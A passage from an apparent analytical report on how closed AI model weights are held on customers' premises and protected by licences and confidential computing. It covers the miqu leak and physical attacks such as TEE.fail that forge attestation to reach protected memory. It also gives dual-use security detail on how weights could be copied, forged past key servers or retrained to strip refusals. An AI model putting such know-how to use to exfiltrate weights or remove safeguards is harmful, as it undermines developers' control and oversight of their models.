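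Anthropic also has other kinds of customer in mind. DonanımHaber mentions chip makers that want to protect their designs, financial firms with private trading strategies and public bodies that handle sensitive data in cyber defence. This list describes a market and doesn't show who has signed a contract.

Dell also announced a plan in 2026 to offer Grok, the model family of Elon Musk's company xAI, on customers' premises. For now, like the three names in Amazon's announcement, this is evidence of an intention to put a model in customers' buildings, not evidence that Grok is running in any of them. Counts of on-premises models should list plans, products that customers can order, and copies in use separately.

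### Whether "on-premises" means possession

The word "on-premises" describes only where a machine is. A customer with an on-premises machine has the model, in the way that someone who downloads Kimi K3 has Kimi K3, only if the customer can read and copy the weights and keep using them without anyone's permission.

At a connected site, such as an AI Factory, the customer controls the doors, the electricity and the cables, and can shut the model down by cutting the electricity or the cables. A customer of the public cloud cannot do that to the machines it uses. But AWS administers the computers, and nobody has suggested that the customer gets a readable file of the model. Cornelißen found no statement that customers own the weights or may take them elsewhere. A customer that ends its contract would presumably keep the room and its power supply but lose the computers and the model.

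Most of AWS's strong security claims here are about protecting the customer from AWS and Anthropic. Its Nitro hardware is supposed to prevent everyone, including AWS's own staff, from seeing the customer's prompts and answers. Anthropic also needs protection from the customer, who has the machine in the building and could, in principle, open it. Amazon's nearest public assurance on this point is that AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic. Infobae, again citing TechCrunch, reports that the latest version of Nitro was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude leave its usual environments.

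An air-gapped site gives the customer more control, because Google cannot see the traffic, push an update or switch the model off remotely. If relations between the two broke down, the copy might go on working for as long as the hardware lasted, unless it needed a licence or key that expired. The customer could then use Gemini without Google's consent, which is a large part of possessing it. As long as the protection around the weights held, the customer still could not copy them to other machines or retrain them as it liked. The air gap itself would not stop people inside the site from doing so.

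A customer has less control at a Cirrascale data centre than at either of the other sites. Cirrascale owns the building, so the customer doesn't control the doors or the electricity. The machines may be reserved for that customer, and they are outside Google's own data centres, which may be enough for some purposes. But to the customer, this is still another company's cloud. It is "on-premises" only if the term means "somewhere other than the developer's premises", which would make Claude on Bedrock on-premises too.

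None of the three therefore gives the customer the model as a download does. In a dispute, a customer with a connected site can stop the model but probably cannot keep it, while one with an air-gapped site may be able to do both. A customer whose model runs at Cirrascale would have to ask Cirrascale to do either.

### The dependence objection

Vendors market these products as offering "sovereignty", but critics object that the customer remains as dependent as before. On the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen compares an AI Factory to a cage that the customer has moved into its own house while AWS and Anthropic keep the key.

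He has several reasons for this. AWS operates the site. AWS and Anthropic decide which models each country can have and when new ones arrive. Anthropic says the site is connected to the customer's existing AWS services after it starts up, and neither company describes a way to run it without a network. The price is not public. AWS promises that nobody at AWS can see the data, but Cornelißen found no independent audit of this.

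His most serious point is about law and politics. AWS and Anthropic are American, and the CLOUD Act, a US law, can give American authorities access to data that an American company controls. It is unclear how this applies to a machine that AWS says it cannot look into, and neither company addressed this in its announcement. The US government could also ban the export of a model, and the customer would then no longer decide what runs in its own data centre.

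The connection to the parent region is also a problem for a bank like Akbank, because the Turkish rules, as Gökçay describes them, cover the location of systems as well as data. If the parent region is in another country, the prompts stay in Turkey but some of the system's management happens abroad. A regulator concerned only with customers' records may accept this, but one that wants the bank to be able to keep operating in a crisis may not.

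The objection is right about continuity, but the product is still useful to the many customers who mainly want to prevent the developer and the cloud company from reading their data. For them, processing data in their own building is a real improvement on the public cloud, as Cornelißen accepts. He quotes The Register's remark that a vendor's pledge not to store data is "a promise rather than a technical barrier". An AI Factory adds a barrier, though outsiders have to rely on AWS's own account of how good it is.

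The effect on the customer also depends on which company withdraws. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, the customer could use another model on the same machines, perhaps one of OpenAI's or one it had trained itself. If AWS stopped running the site, the customer would lose all of these models at once. Although most of the headlines were about Claude, Akbank would therefore rely far more on AWS than on Anthropic.

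A vendor cannot fully meet this objection with a closed model. If a customer could run Claude for ever, whatever AWS, Anthropic or the American government decided, Anthropic would no longer control that copy. Vendors can ease the customer's dependence with longer contracts or guaranteed notice before a model becomes unavailable, but they cannot remove it without giving up the control that makes the model closed.

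For customers who must be able to operate independently, Cornelißen recommends open-weight models, on their own hardware or with a European host. As a compromise, he mentions an option Anthropic introduced in November 2026 that lets customers run the Managed Agents software in their own networks with a model of their choice. They can then replace the model if necessary, but they still rely on Anthropic for the software around it.

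## Closed models that customers run themselves

Some developers deliver closed weights under licence, so a customer can run a closed model without a cloud company's staff in its data centre. The customer's own staff then control who can open the weights file. In an AI Factory, AWS's staff and hardware keep the weights from the customer, but a developer that hands over its weights under licence has to rely mostly on the contract to protect them.

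The French developer Mistral AI and the Canadian developer Cohere offer closed models that companies can run themselves. OpenAI has done something similar for an American nuclear-weapons laboratory.

### Mistral Medium 3

Mistral released Medium 3 in May 2025 without publishing its weights. Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, found its deployment options more interesting than its low price, because Mistral also offered the model for "self-hosted environments of four GPUs and above". (GPUs are the graphics chips that run most AI models.) According to The Decoder's *EU's leading AI startup Mistral unveils Medium 3 and Le Chat Enterprise*, Mistral claimed more than 90 per cent of the performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's better models, which would make Medium 3 fairly strong, though not among the very best.

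Four chips make a small machine by the standards of this field. NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3 Overview* lists the H100 as the test hardware, and the usual version of that chip has 80 gigabytes of memory:

4 chips × 80 gigabytes each = 320 gigabytes

If four of these chips are enough, the weights take up less than the chips' combined 320 gigabytes of memory, which also has to hold the prompts and intermediate results. The download for Kimi K3 is nearly five times that size, so a copy of Medium 3 would be even easier to carry out of a building.

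Suppose the Dublin insurer had licensed Medium 3 for its claims program. NVIDIA tells customers in its overview to contact Mistral if they want to deploy the model in their own environment, and the insurer could not have downloaded it from a public site. After signing, the insurer could have received Medium 3 as a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. NVIDIA's *Build Agents and Understand Long Docs with Mistral Medium 3* describes such a container, part of the company's NIM product line, and mentions a "private license". Mistral AI has a form for companies that want to buy such a licence.

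The insurer would then have put the container on its own server and directed the claims program to it. A table in Mistral AI's *AI Studio*, a guide to the company's platform, describes the infrastructure for the self-hosted version as "Owned & Managed by Client". The client also provides the network, storage and computing power. Mistral would see the insurer's prompts only if the insurer chose to send them.

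The insurer could also have retrained the model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said in McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn* that Mistral licenses the weights so that a customer's technical team can modify them "at will". This gives customers more freedom than fine-tuning through an API, and they could use it to train the model on insurance or to remove its refusals.

None of these descriptions mentions a technical lock on the file. NVIDIA says that Medium 3 works with open-source inference engines like vLLM, which load a model's weights into memory and run them. An administrator of an ordinary server can normally read anything its programs can read, so the insurer's administrators could probably have copied the weights. Hardware locks would prevent this, and Mistral may use protections it doesn't advertise, but nothing it has published suggests that a self-hosting customer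 needs special hardware to unlock the model.

### What Mistral's licence requires

Without a technical lock on the weights, Mistral relies on its customers' contractual promises. A clause on "Specific Access" in Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* calls model weights "highly confidential" and requires customers who have access to them to protect them at least as strictly as their own confidential information of similar sensitivity. If anyone gets unauthorised access, the customer must tell Mistral immediately and state when it happened and which model it affected.

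This standard depends on how well the customer protects its own secrets. A bank that guards its trading records closely has to guard the weights just as closely, while a firm that is careless with its own secrets can argue that it need not protect Mistral's weights much better. Carelessness would not be a complete defence, because the clause also requires the customer to ensure confidentiality. But the clause sets no minimum that an engineer could check, such as encrypted storage or a limit on how many employees can open the file.

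Customers who run Mistral AI's models on their own infrastructure also accept its *Additional Terms*, which make them solely responsible for configuring that infrastructure. Every quarter they report how much they have used the models. The reports go to an address that begins with "ar", presumably for accounts receivable, so Mistral seems to want them more for billing than for security.

The same terms let Mistral AI audit a customer once a year at Mistral's expense, during the agreement and for a year after it ends. The customer must give the auditors access to its premises and computer systems. These audits may well discourage a company from running more copies than it pays for. They are much less useful against someone hiding a copy, because Mistral has to give ten business days' notice and no inspection can rule out a copy on a drive in somebody's home.

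Mistral's general commercial terms fit this arrangement rather badly. *Provision record*, by the terms-tracking website ConductAtlas, quotes a ban on attempts to discover the "underlying components" of Mistral's products, including the weights. That makes sense for API users, but a customer with Specific Access already has the weights. ConductAtlas also reports that Mistral's usage policy does not apply to models on customers' infrastructure. If this automated reading is right, any rules about misuse have to come from the individual contract. Those contracts are private, and large customers probably negotiate changes.

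### Which Mistral models are still closed

Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3* lists the model as deprecated since 22 May 2026 and recommends Medium 3.5 instead. This may matter little to a customer with its own copy, because Mistral AI's *Models Overview* labels its list of deprecated and retired models "Serverless-only", Mistral's term for the API that it runs itself. A self-hosted copy of Medium 3 would presumably keep working, and the customer could use it for as long as its licence allowed.

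Medium 3.5 shares its name with a closed model, but Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) says that the company released it "as open weights under a Modified MIT license". Mistral also sells commercial licences for it. The Decoder confirms that anyone can download the files and notes that the licence makes exceptions for companies with high revenue. For Devstral 2, a coding model with a licence of the same name, Mistral withholds all rights from companies whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month. If the terms for Medium 3.5 are similar, a large bank would need Mistral's permission to use the weights, even though they are public.

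Mistral deprecated Medium 3.5 as well, on 31 October 2026. Its replacement, Large 4, is also open-weight, so the company's main general-purpose models are no longer closed.

Mistral AI's remaining closed models have narrower uses. Its model page gives the label "Premier", which Medium 3 also had, to the document reader OCR 4.1, the code models Codestral and Codestral Embed, and the speech-to-text model Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2, which Mistral has since deprecated.

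Mistral's pages conflict on whether customers can host these models themselves. *AI Studio* offers self-deployment of "both open and frontier" models with support from Mistral, and another Mistral page says that customers can host the company's models anywhere, with a licence for commercial use. But *Deployment* says that commercial models are available only through cloud providers or Mistral Compute, the company's own cloud. Perhaps *Deployment* lists only the standard options, not arrangements that customers have to negotiate. OCR 4.1 and Codestral are best described as closed models that Mistral may license for self-hosting on request.

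### Cohere's private deployments

According to Cohere's documents, customers can run its models on their own hardware or in a private section of a public cloud, and they manage the infrastructure in both cases. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* says the model can be "fully network-isolated". Cohere's *Private deployments* estimates that set-up takes less than a day if the customer already has suitable machines. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment*, the customer gets a list of containers and a licence key to download them.

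Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* says customers can copy the container "anywhere you want", including to an air-gapped site. Customers need the key to download the container, but the guide describes no further check when the model starts, which takes one command. An engineer with suitable chips at home could apparently run a copy there without Cohere's permission.

These guides cover all of Cohere's private deployments and don't distinguish models with unpublished weights from any that the public can also download. They show how Cohere delivers a model, but not how many closed models it delivers this way.

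The licence that Cohere updated in July 2026, for customers who buy through a resale partner, has several terms that bear on the weights:

- The customer may not pass the products on to anyone else, reverse engineer them, or use them to build a competing model.
- It is solely responsible for the security of its own environment. It must keep the products confidential and send Cohere reports on its use.
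- Cohere, the partner or an outside auditor can inspect this use at ten days' notice, during the contract and for a year afterwards.
- When the contract ends, the customer has five days to remove or delete the products. Cohere can ask it to certify that it has done so.

The licence also bans modification, which it defines broadly enough to include customisation. Yet Cohere's containers include software for fine-tuning, and another clause mentions fine-tuning as something customers might do. Cohere probably allows fine-tuning with its own tools and forbids other changes, which gives customers less freedom than Mensch's "at will".

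Cohere reserves the right to suspend a customer's access and to build in "measures designed to verify or prevent unauthorized or illegal use", which would let it add a lock that disables the model. Without such a lock, Cohere can suspend a copy on an isolated network only by telling the customer to stop using it. Cohere also says it has "zero access" to the data that customers process, so it may have no reason to do this unless somebody reports a breach of its terms.

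A contract can still deter a company. The licence caps Cohere's liability to a customer at twelve months' fees, but sets no matching cap on the customer's liability to Cohere. A company that let a valuable model escape could face a large claim and embarrassment in front of its other suppliers. But the contract is with the company, and the person who copies the file may be an employee who has much less to lose and expects to stay anonymous.

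### The miqu leak

This happened to Mistral in January 2024. According to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" put the files of miqu-1-70b, a model with 70 billion parameters, on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, on or about January 28. An anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to them the same day.

The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the model matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's best published model, in most early tests. On one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4.

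Users soon suspected a connection with Mistral, because the model's Hugging Face entry specified Mistral's prompt format. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model compresses its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. At four bits per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up about 35 gigabytes, which is small enough for an enthusiast's home computer.

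Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked the model for publicity, since it had released Mixtral with almost no announcement. Mensch wrote in a post on 31 January, reproduced in Dataconomy (2024), that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. He did not name the employee or the customer.

Mistral had retrained Meta's published Llama 2 in a hurry to make the model, so that Mistral could start working with a few selected customers. Mensch said the main training had finished on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. The "old" model was therefore about four months old when it leaked.

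A watermark is a hidden mark that can identify a copy. Mistral may have learned from it whose copy this was, though Mensch did not say so, but it did not stop people using the model. Before Mensch's post, another user had already produced an unquantised version. Such a conversion cannot restore the precision lost in compression, but it makes the weights easier to train further. Labonne expected improved versions to follow soon.

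Mistral apparently did not try to have the files removed. Mensch left a comment under the Hugging Face entry suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and the entry was still online when VentureBeat published its article. The early reports mention no action against the employee or the customer.

The leak shows that a customer's employee can publish weights the developer has chosen not to release, and that the developer may learn of it at the same time as everyone else. A watermark and a business relationship are not enough to prevent this. The leak is weaker evidence about Mistral's current contract terms, because Mensch said the company had distributed the model "quite openly", which suggests that its early customers had few precautions to follow.

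A single leak also doesn't show how often such leaks happen, because the public does not know how many customers received the files. Mensch spoke of "a few selected customers". One leak among five customers would be alarming, much more so than one among five hundred. Today's customers may also have copies that nobody has leaked, or that someone has stolen without disclosing it.

Mistral could joke about the leak because the model was a stopgap built on weights that Meta had already published, and the company was about to replace it with a better one. A developer that gave customers its best model would lose far more from a leak, so it would presumably choose those customers more carefully and watch them more closely. But thieves would also have a stronger reason to steal the model. We can't tell from the miqu case which effect is larger.

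### OpenAI's models on Venado

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement with OpenAI to "install" the company's latest o-series models on Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers. These reasoning models worked through a problem in steps before answering. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft would jointly deploy o1 or another o-series model.

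Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, far more than one copy of a model needs. It spent its first year on research in fields such as materials and energy before the laboratory moved it to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running o3 by 28 August 2025. *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2025) mentions only "o-series" models. The agency oversees America's nuclear-weapons laboratories, and researchers at three of them (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) share the machine to study, among other things, the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats.

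The laboratory's announcements do not say who administers o3 from day to day. Triad National Security manages Los Alamos for the government, and Venado is the laboratory's own computer, so Triad's staff probably administer o3. OpenAI or Microsoft may have kept some people there after the installation. The system is most likely customer-operated, but this is less certain than for Mistral's and Cohere's customers, whose suppliers say plainly that the customer manages the machines.

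It is also unclear whether newer models followed o3. The August announcement said only that the laboratory would have more AI computing and planned to add a machine for basic science in 2026.

Los Alamos and a company that licenses Medium 3 each have a working copy of a closed model on their own machines, and the model's developer relies on them to learn what happens there. Both therefore count among the organisations outside the AI and cloud industries that hold closed weights.

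Customers differ greatly in how well they can protect a copy. Mistral requires them to guard the weights as they guard their own secrets, which at Los Alamos include research on nuclear weapons. People need security clearance to use a classified network, and they cannot simply upload a file from it to Hugging Face. An employee there trying to repeat the miqu leak would risk far more than losing a job, and would have to get the weights past barriers that most companies do not have.

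On the other hand, OpenAI probably has less power over the laboratory than Mistral has over an ordinary company. An auditor could not enter a classified site without clearance. The customer is ultimately the American government, which can regulate OpenAI and whose goodwill OpenAI wants. Axios reported that OpenAI presented the agreement as part of its effort to work with the Trump administration. The announcements give no licence terms, so we don't know whether OpenAI could require Los Alamos to delete o3. Even with that right, OpenAI would find it harder to make the laboratory stop using the model than to make a commercial licensee stop, though the laboratory is less likely to let the weights leak.

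## How a host can run weights that it is not meant to read

A developer can encrypt its weights before it sends them to another company. A host that has only the encrypted file cannot read the weights, but it cannot run the model either. Inference is mostly multiplication, and multiplying by an encrypted weight gives a useless result. If encryption turns a weight of 0.5 into 8,319, the processor needs the 0.5 back before it can multiply by it.

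Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but the technical paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) judges it too immature for models of this size and speed. The host's hardware must therefore contain readable weights whenever the model runs, and the machine's design determines who can access them.

On an ordinary server, any administrator can read the model's weights. The operating system manages every program's memory, and cloud machines also have a hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones. Whoever controls either of them can normally copy what a program has in memory. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor close off part of the memory. The developer releases the key that decrypts the weights only after the hardware has proved which software is running there.

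Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, wrote the paper with Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject because other companies run Claude. The uses they list include deploying a model to cloud companies or customers' premises without sharing the model with them. The paper sets out a design and its risks, but does not describe how any particular product works.

### From the encrypted file to the first answer

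In this example, the Dublin insurer's claims program uses a closed model hosted by a cloud company. The company follows a version of the paper's design that protects both the weights and the prompts.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and the architecture and uploads them to the cloud company's storage. The key stays on a key server, a machine that stores keys and decides which programs may use them. In this example the developer runs it.
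2. The cloud company starts an isolated virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, blocks the operating system and hypervisor from reading it, and disables the debugging tools that engineers use to inspect running programs. Inside is a small program called a loader, which contains no secrets yet.
3. As the machine starts, a security chip measures its software. It calculates a hash of each part, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code.
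4. The hardware puts these fingerprints in a report and signs it with a private key of its own. This is the attestation. The report also contains a temporary public key that the loader has just created.
5. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones the developer has approved. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the loader's temporary public key and sends it back. The message crosses the cloud company's network, but only the loader can open it.
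6. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the graphics chips.
7. The insurer's program checks an attestation report too, then encrypts a claim so that only the isolated machine can read it. The loader decrypts the claim, runs the model on it, and encrypts the summary before sending it back.

| Party | Encrypted weights | Readable weights | Claims and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes, in its own copy | No |
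| Cloud company | Yes | No | No, only their size and timing |
| Insurer | No | No | Yes |
| Isolated machine and its graphics chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cloud company can still switch the machine off, and the developer can see from the key server's log when a machine requested the key.

Protecting prompts is separate from protecting weights. If the insurer sent its claims over an ordinary encrypted connection that ended at the cloud company's servers, the cloud company could read every claim but still not the weights. A host could also protect the prompts and leave the weights open to its own staff. A product advertised as "confidential" AI may therefore not protect the developer's weights.

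### Getting the weights to the graphics chips

Large models run on graphics chips or other accelerators, but many descriptions of confidential computing are about the main processor. The weights have to travel from the main processor to the accelerator.

Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, can receive encrypted weights, decrypt them in their own private memory and encrypt the results before sending them out. They also produce an attestation report, so the key server can check the accelerator as well as the main processor.

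Engineers can connect other accelerators to the isolated machine and block everything else on the computer from using them. The weights cross that connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this method "is not airtight".

Anthropic was working around this gap in 2025. Its post *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), which accompanied the paper, describes a loader that looks like an accelerator to the rest of the system. Most of the inference software, which changes often, runs outside the isolated machine and sends jobs to the loader, but never has the decrypted weights. The loader accepts only signed programs that several engineers have reviewed.

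Anthropic said it would rely on its compute providers to secure the data centres and the hypervisor until the hardware improved. This is a large exception, because the provider is the organisation that is not supposed to read the weights. Anthropic also said that the work was early and that it was too soon to predict what products would come of it, so the post is not evidence that Claude runs this way on Bedrock or anywhere else.

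The gap matters more for a developer that uses many kinds of chip. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips, and elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Because a thief needs only one copy, the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them, as the same commentary points out.

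### The loader and the keys

Attestation proves that an approved program is running, but not that the program was safe to approve. The loader handles readable weights and prompts, so a few hidden lines of code in it could send either elsewhere.

The developer has to worry about the weights if the cloud company builds the loader, and the insurer has to worry about its claims if the developer builds it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all three be able to inspect the source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which each party builds the program from the source code and checks that everyone's result is identical.

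The location of the key server matters at least as much. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient option, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the company then "essentially has access to" the key and could decrypt the weights by bypassing its own rules. An outsider who took over the developer's administrator account on that cloud could also find the encrypted file, change the rule controlling who may use the key, and decrypt the weights without touching the isolated machine.

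A developer that runs its own key server avoids this, but it has to build the server well and protect its connection to the host. The strictest option is to create and keep the key inside the isolated machine. This is hard to engineer, partly because some of these machines have no permanent storage, so the key is lost when the power goes off.

How well encryption protects a hosted model's weights depends on who controls the keys. Anthropic's guide to Claude on Bedrock covers logins, regions and quotas in detail but does not mention keys for the weights. If AWS controls the keys, encryption may protect Claude's weights from outsiders and most AWS employees, but not from AWS as a company.

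### Gemini on a customer's server

Google gives more detail about how it protects Gemini on customers' premises. For the connected version of Google Distributed Cloud, a customer buys a particular Dell server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 chips, according to Google Cloud. The customer gives Google the server's identification details, and a Google technician visits to install the software.

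Intel's SGX, a technology for isolating programs in memory, provides the attestation for Gemini's Confidential VMs. The checks continue after start-up through a regular "heartbeat" signal between the server and Google. If the signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns.

Google Cloud says its security protects the developer's weights as well as the customer's prompts. NVIDIA makes a similar claim for Gemini on its newer Blackwell chips. It says that nobody can view or change users' prompts or fine-tuning data, and that model owners can prevent unauthorised access. It calls this combination "dual-layer protection". Dell sells servers with these chips for Gemini.

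Google has a good reason to mention weights, because it owns the model but does not control who enters the building where the machine is kept or who works there. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, an article on the air-gapped version, goes further and makes the very strong claim that even someone in physical possession of the hardware cannot get the weights.

The documentation lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, relatively cheap model from 2025, for the connected version, so Google would not lose its best model if that version's protections failed. Anthropic is taking a bigger risk with AI Factories, because customers there can get Claude Opus.

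### Zero operator access

Amazon's main security claim for Claude in AI Factories is "Zero Operator Access". AWS and Anthropic both use this phrase, but they don't always mean the same operators.

Anthropic's guide to Bedrock uses "zero operator access" to mean that Anthropic's staff cannot get into the machines that run Claude. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, about the software that runs models on Bedrock, uses the term to mean that AWS's own operators have no technical means of reaching customers' data. Both promises are valuable to the insurer, but neither is a promise to Anthropic about its weights.

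Amazon went a little further in December 2026, saying that Nitro v7 provides Zero Operator Access for Trainium and Nvidia chips. Nitro is the specialised hardware and software that AWS uses to isolate its customers' machines. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* describes Nitro v7 only as a new generation of network cards, which take over networking work from a server's main processor. Such a card can help keep administrators out because it lets them manage the server's connections without logging in to the part that runs the customer's programs.

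If no operator can reach the memory of these chips, no operator can read the weights there. Nitro v7 therefore probably protects Claude's weights from individual AWS employees while the model is running. But in explaining the feature, Amazon discusses customer content and doesn't say how it encrypts the weights on disk or who can decrypt them.

AWS says elsewhere that Nitro stops anyone, including its own staff, from accessing "your sensitive AI workloads and data". "Your" refers to the AWS customer. On the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic administers the machines, so presumably it is the customer and the promise covers its weights. On Bedrock, the Bedrock team owns the accounts in which Claude runs, and the insurer is the customer. The promise to Anthropic is therefore much clearer on the Claude Platform than on Bedrock, although the same hardware could protect Claude equally well on both.

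Stronger promises may exist in private, since Nitro v7 reportedly helped persuade Anthropic to allow Claude on customers' premises. But UA.News' *AWS cloud service to allow running Claude model in data centers* attributes that claim to Amazon, the supplier, and the public cannot see what Anthropic checked.

AWS also has more roles here than Google does in the Gemini product. Google relies on Intel to vouch for the processor, whereas AWS designs Nitro's isolation hardware, writes its software and operates the service. Nitro therefore helps Anthropic a great deal if it distrusts a few AWS employees, but much less if it distrusts AWS itself.

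### Signing keys and software flaws

Confidential computing replaces trust in the host with trust in a smaller number of things, including the private key that signs attestation reports. Anyone who obtains such a key can forge a report that approved software is running in protected hardware, and a key server that relies on the signature will release the key that decrypts the weights.

The hardware may also be compromised before it is put into use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention tampering at the manufacturer and on the way to the data centre. For the connected version of Gemini, the customer has to buy and install the server before ordering the software, so the customer may have the machine for some time before Google's technician sees it.

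Software errors can also expose the weights. A bug in the loader could let an attacker take over the isolated machine from outside, or an engineer could leave debugging switched on. Old versions are a particular problem because a loader with a known flaw still produces a genuine attestation report. Unless someone removes its fingerprint from the key server's approved list, an attacker can start the old version and use the flaw to get the weights.

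Even the encrypted file has some value to a thief, who can store it and wait for a stolen key or a better way to break the encryption. This risk seems less urgent than the others, since today's best model will probably be far behind by then. It would matter more for a model that could do serious harm even once outdated.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on the processor features behind confidential computing. All three required physical access to the server, where the researchers put a device between the processor and its memory.

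Intel summarises two attacks on SGX, both on older servers. In WireTap, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University observed encrypted memory and worked out some of its contents. In Battering RAM, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham were able to read and change memory that SGX was supposed to protect. Intel says attackers could use either method to get SGX's attestation keys. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, the WireTap team needed less than $1,000 of hardware and under 45 minutes to get a signing key. Reports forged with that key passed Intel's standard check.

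These attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory, but newer machines use DDR5. The WireTap researchers then extended their work to DDR5. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack also cost less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment. An earlier study had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000, and companies that relied on the technology had argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive tools.

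TEE.fail broke SGX, Intel's newer TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. TDX isolates a whole virtual machine, much as in the insurer's example. The researchers extracted attestation keys from the Intel machines even though these were fully up to date and had Intel's trusted status.

The researchers got around the protection on Nvidia's chips without having to break the chips themselves. They presented an attestation report from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as if it came from their own, and then ran software with no protection while passing the checks. One of the programs they tested was an interface for a language model. They did not claim to have taken a closed model's weights, but a key server that accepts such a report may send the key to a machine whose owner can read everything on it.

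Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the work extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but says that its technology is still not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue a fix. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that an update could not repair the memory encryption in existing processors, and they expect such attacks to stay possible for the foreseeable future.

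The chip makers' position is reasonable, because they designed these features for data centres where a trusted operator guards the machines, and they had said before the attacks that the protection against physical access was incomplete. But other companies built products on these features for settings where nobody trusts the operator. The researchers' examples were mostly blockchain services, where a stranger could join with a server at home. A closed model in a customer's building has a similar weakness, although the developer knows who the customer is.

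### The customer's building and the cloud region

In a cloud region, an attacker has to get past the cloud company's guards, or work for the company, and then find one of the right machines among thousands. Tampering with a server is risky with colleagues and cameras around. The cloud company could attack the machines itself and take as long as it wanted, but it would be betraying a business partner, and its business depends on customers trusting it.

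When a model runs in a customer's building, the people the developer most needs to keep from reading the weights may have a key to the server room, and they know which machine runs the model. With the connected version of Gemini, they are also expected to handle that machine. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* makes the customer responsible for "procuring, deploying, and maintaining" the server, so opening the case to replace a memory module is ordinary maintenance.

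The certified Gemini server has fifth-generation Xeon processors and DDR5 memory, the same processor generation and memory type that TEE.fail attacked. This doesn't show that anyone could take Gemini's weights from the server, because Google may have added defences that it does not advertise, and an attacker would need more than an attestation key. But without further evidence, it is hard to accept that physical possession of this kind of hardware gives no access to the weights.

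The remedies that Chuang and colleagues describe don't help much here either. One is to check that a server is in a secure data centre before sending it secrets. Another is to accept only processors listed as being in places known to be secure. Google already has the identification details of each customer's server, so it could refuse requests from any other machine. That would stop a stranger with a forged report, but not the customer, whose own machine is on the list.

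The heartbeat helps somewhat. If somebody disconnects the server for long enough, the model stops and Google can ask why. But servers also go offline for repairs and power cuts, and the model is allowed to start again when the connection returns. At an air-gapped site, Google would not have even this signal.

AI Factories may be safer in this respect, because AWS supplies and operates the machines. It could keep them in a locked cage, monitor them with cameras and let only its own staff open them. Amazon has not said publicly which of these precautions it takes. In 2025 Anthropic was relying on its compute providers for physical security, but AWS can't provide that in an AI Factory unless the customer, who owns the building, cooperates.

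Stealing a model would be an absurd risk for most customers, such as a bank. The more plausible attacker is an employee, or a government that can order the bank to let it into the data centre. Confidential computing makes theft much harder than on an ordinary server, where an administrator could copy the weights from a desk, but the building's physical security still matters.

### What outsiders have checked

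Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders can't easily verify a cloud company's claim that its operators have no access. For AWS's Nitro system, they cite a public 2023 report by the security company NCC Group as third-party verification. The report is better evidence than a product announcement, but it is three years older than Amazon's announcement about Nitro v7, so it cannot cover the new cards or the way AWS runs them in a customer's building.

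Google's documentation for the connected version of Gemini names no outside auditor. Its attestation lets Google check the customer's server, but this is no substitute for an independent review of the whole system. On Google's public cloud, customers can have Intel's attestation service, rather than Google, verify the machines that Google runs. This reduces how much they have to trust Google, but requires them to put more trust in Intel.

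The academic attacks serve as independent tests of Intel's, AMD's and Nvidia's products, which did badly against attackers with physical access. Chuang and colleagues do not list Amazon's Nitro among the systems they broke, but they may not have tried to break it, since a researcher can buy an Intel server second-hand but cannot easily buy one of Amazon's.

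## Monitoring, safeguards and withdrawal when another company is the host

A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, turn customers away, correct the model and switch it off. When another company hosts the model, the developer usually keeps some influence over this work but no longer does all of it itself. In late 2026, developers and hosts divided the work roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Who looks for misuse | Who runs the filters | Who admits users | Who can switch the model off |
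|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
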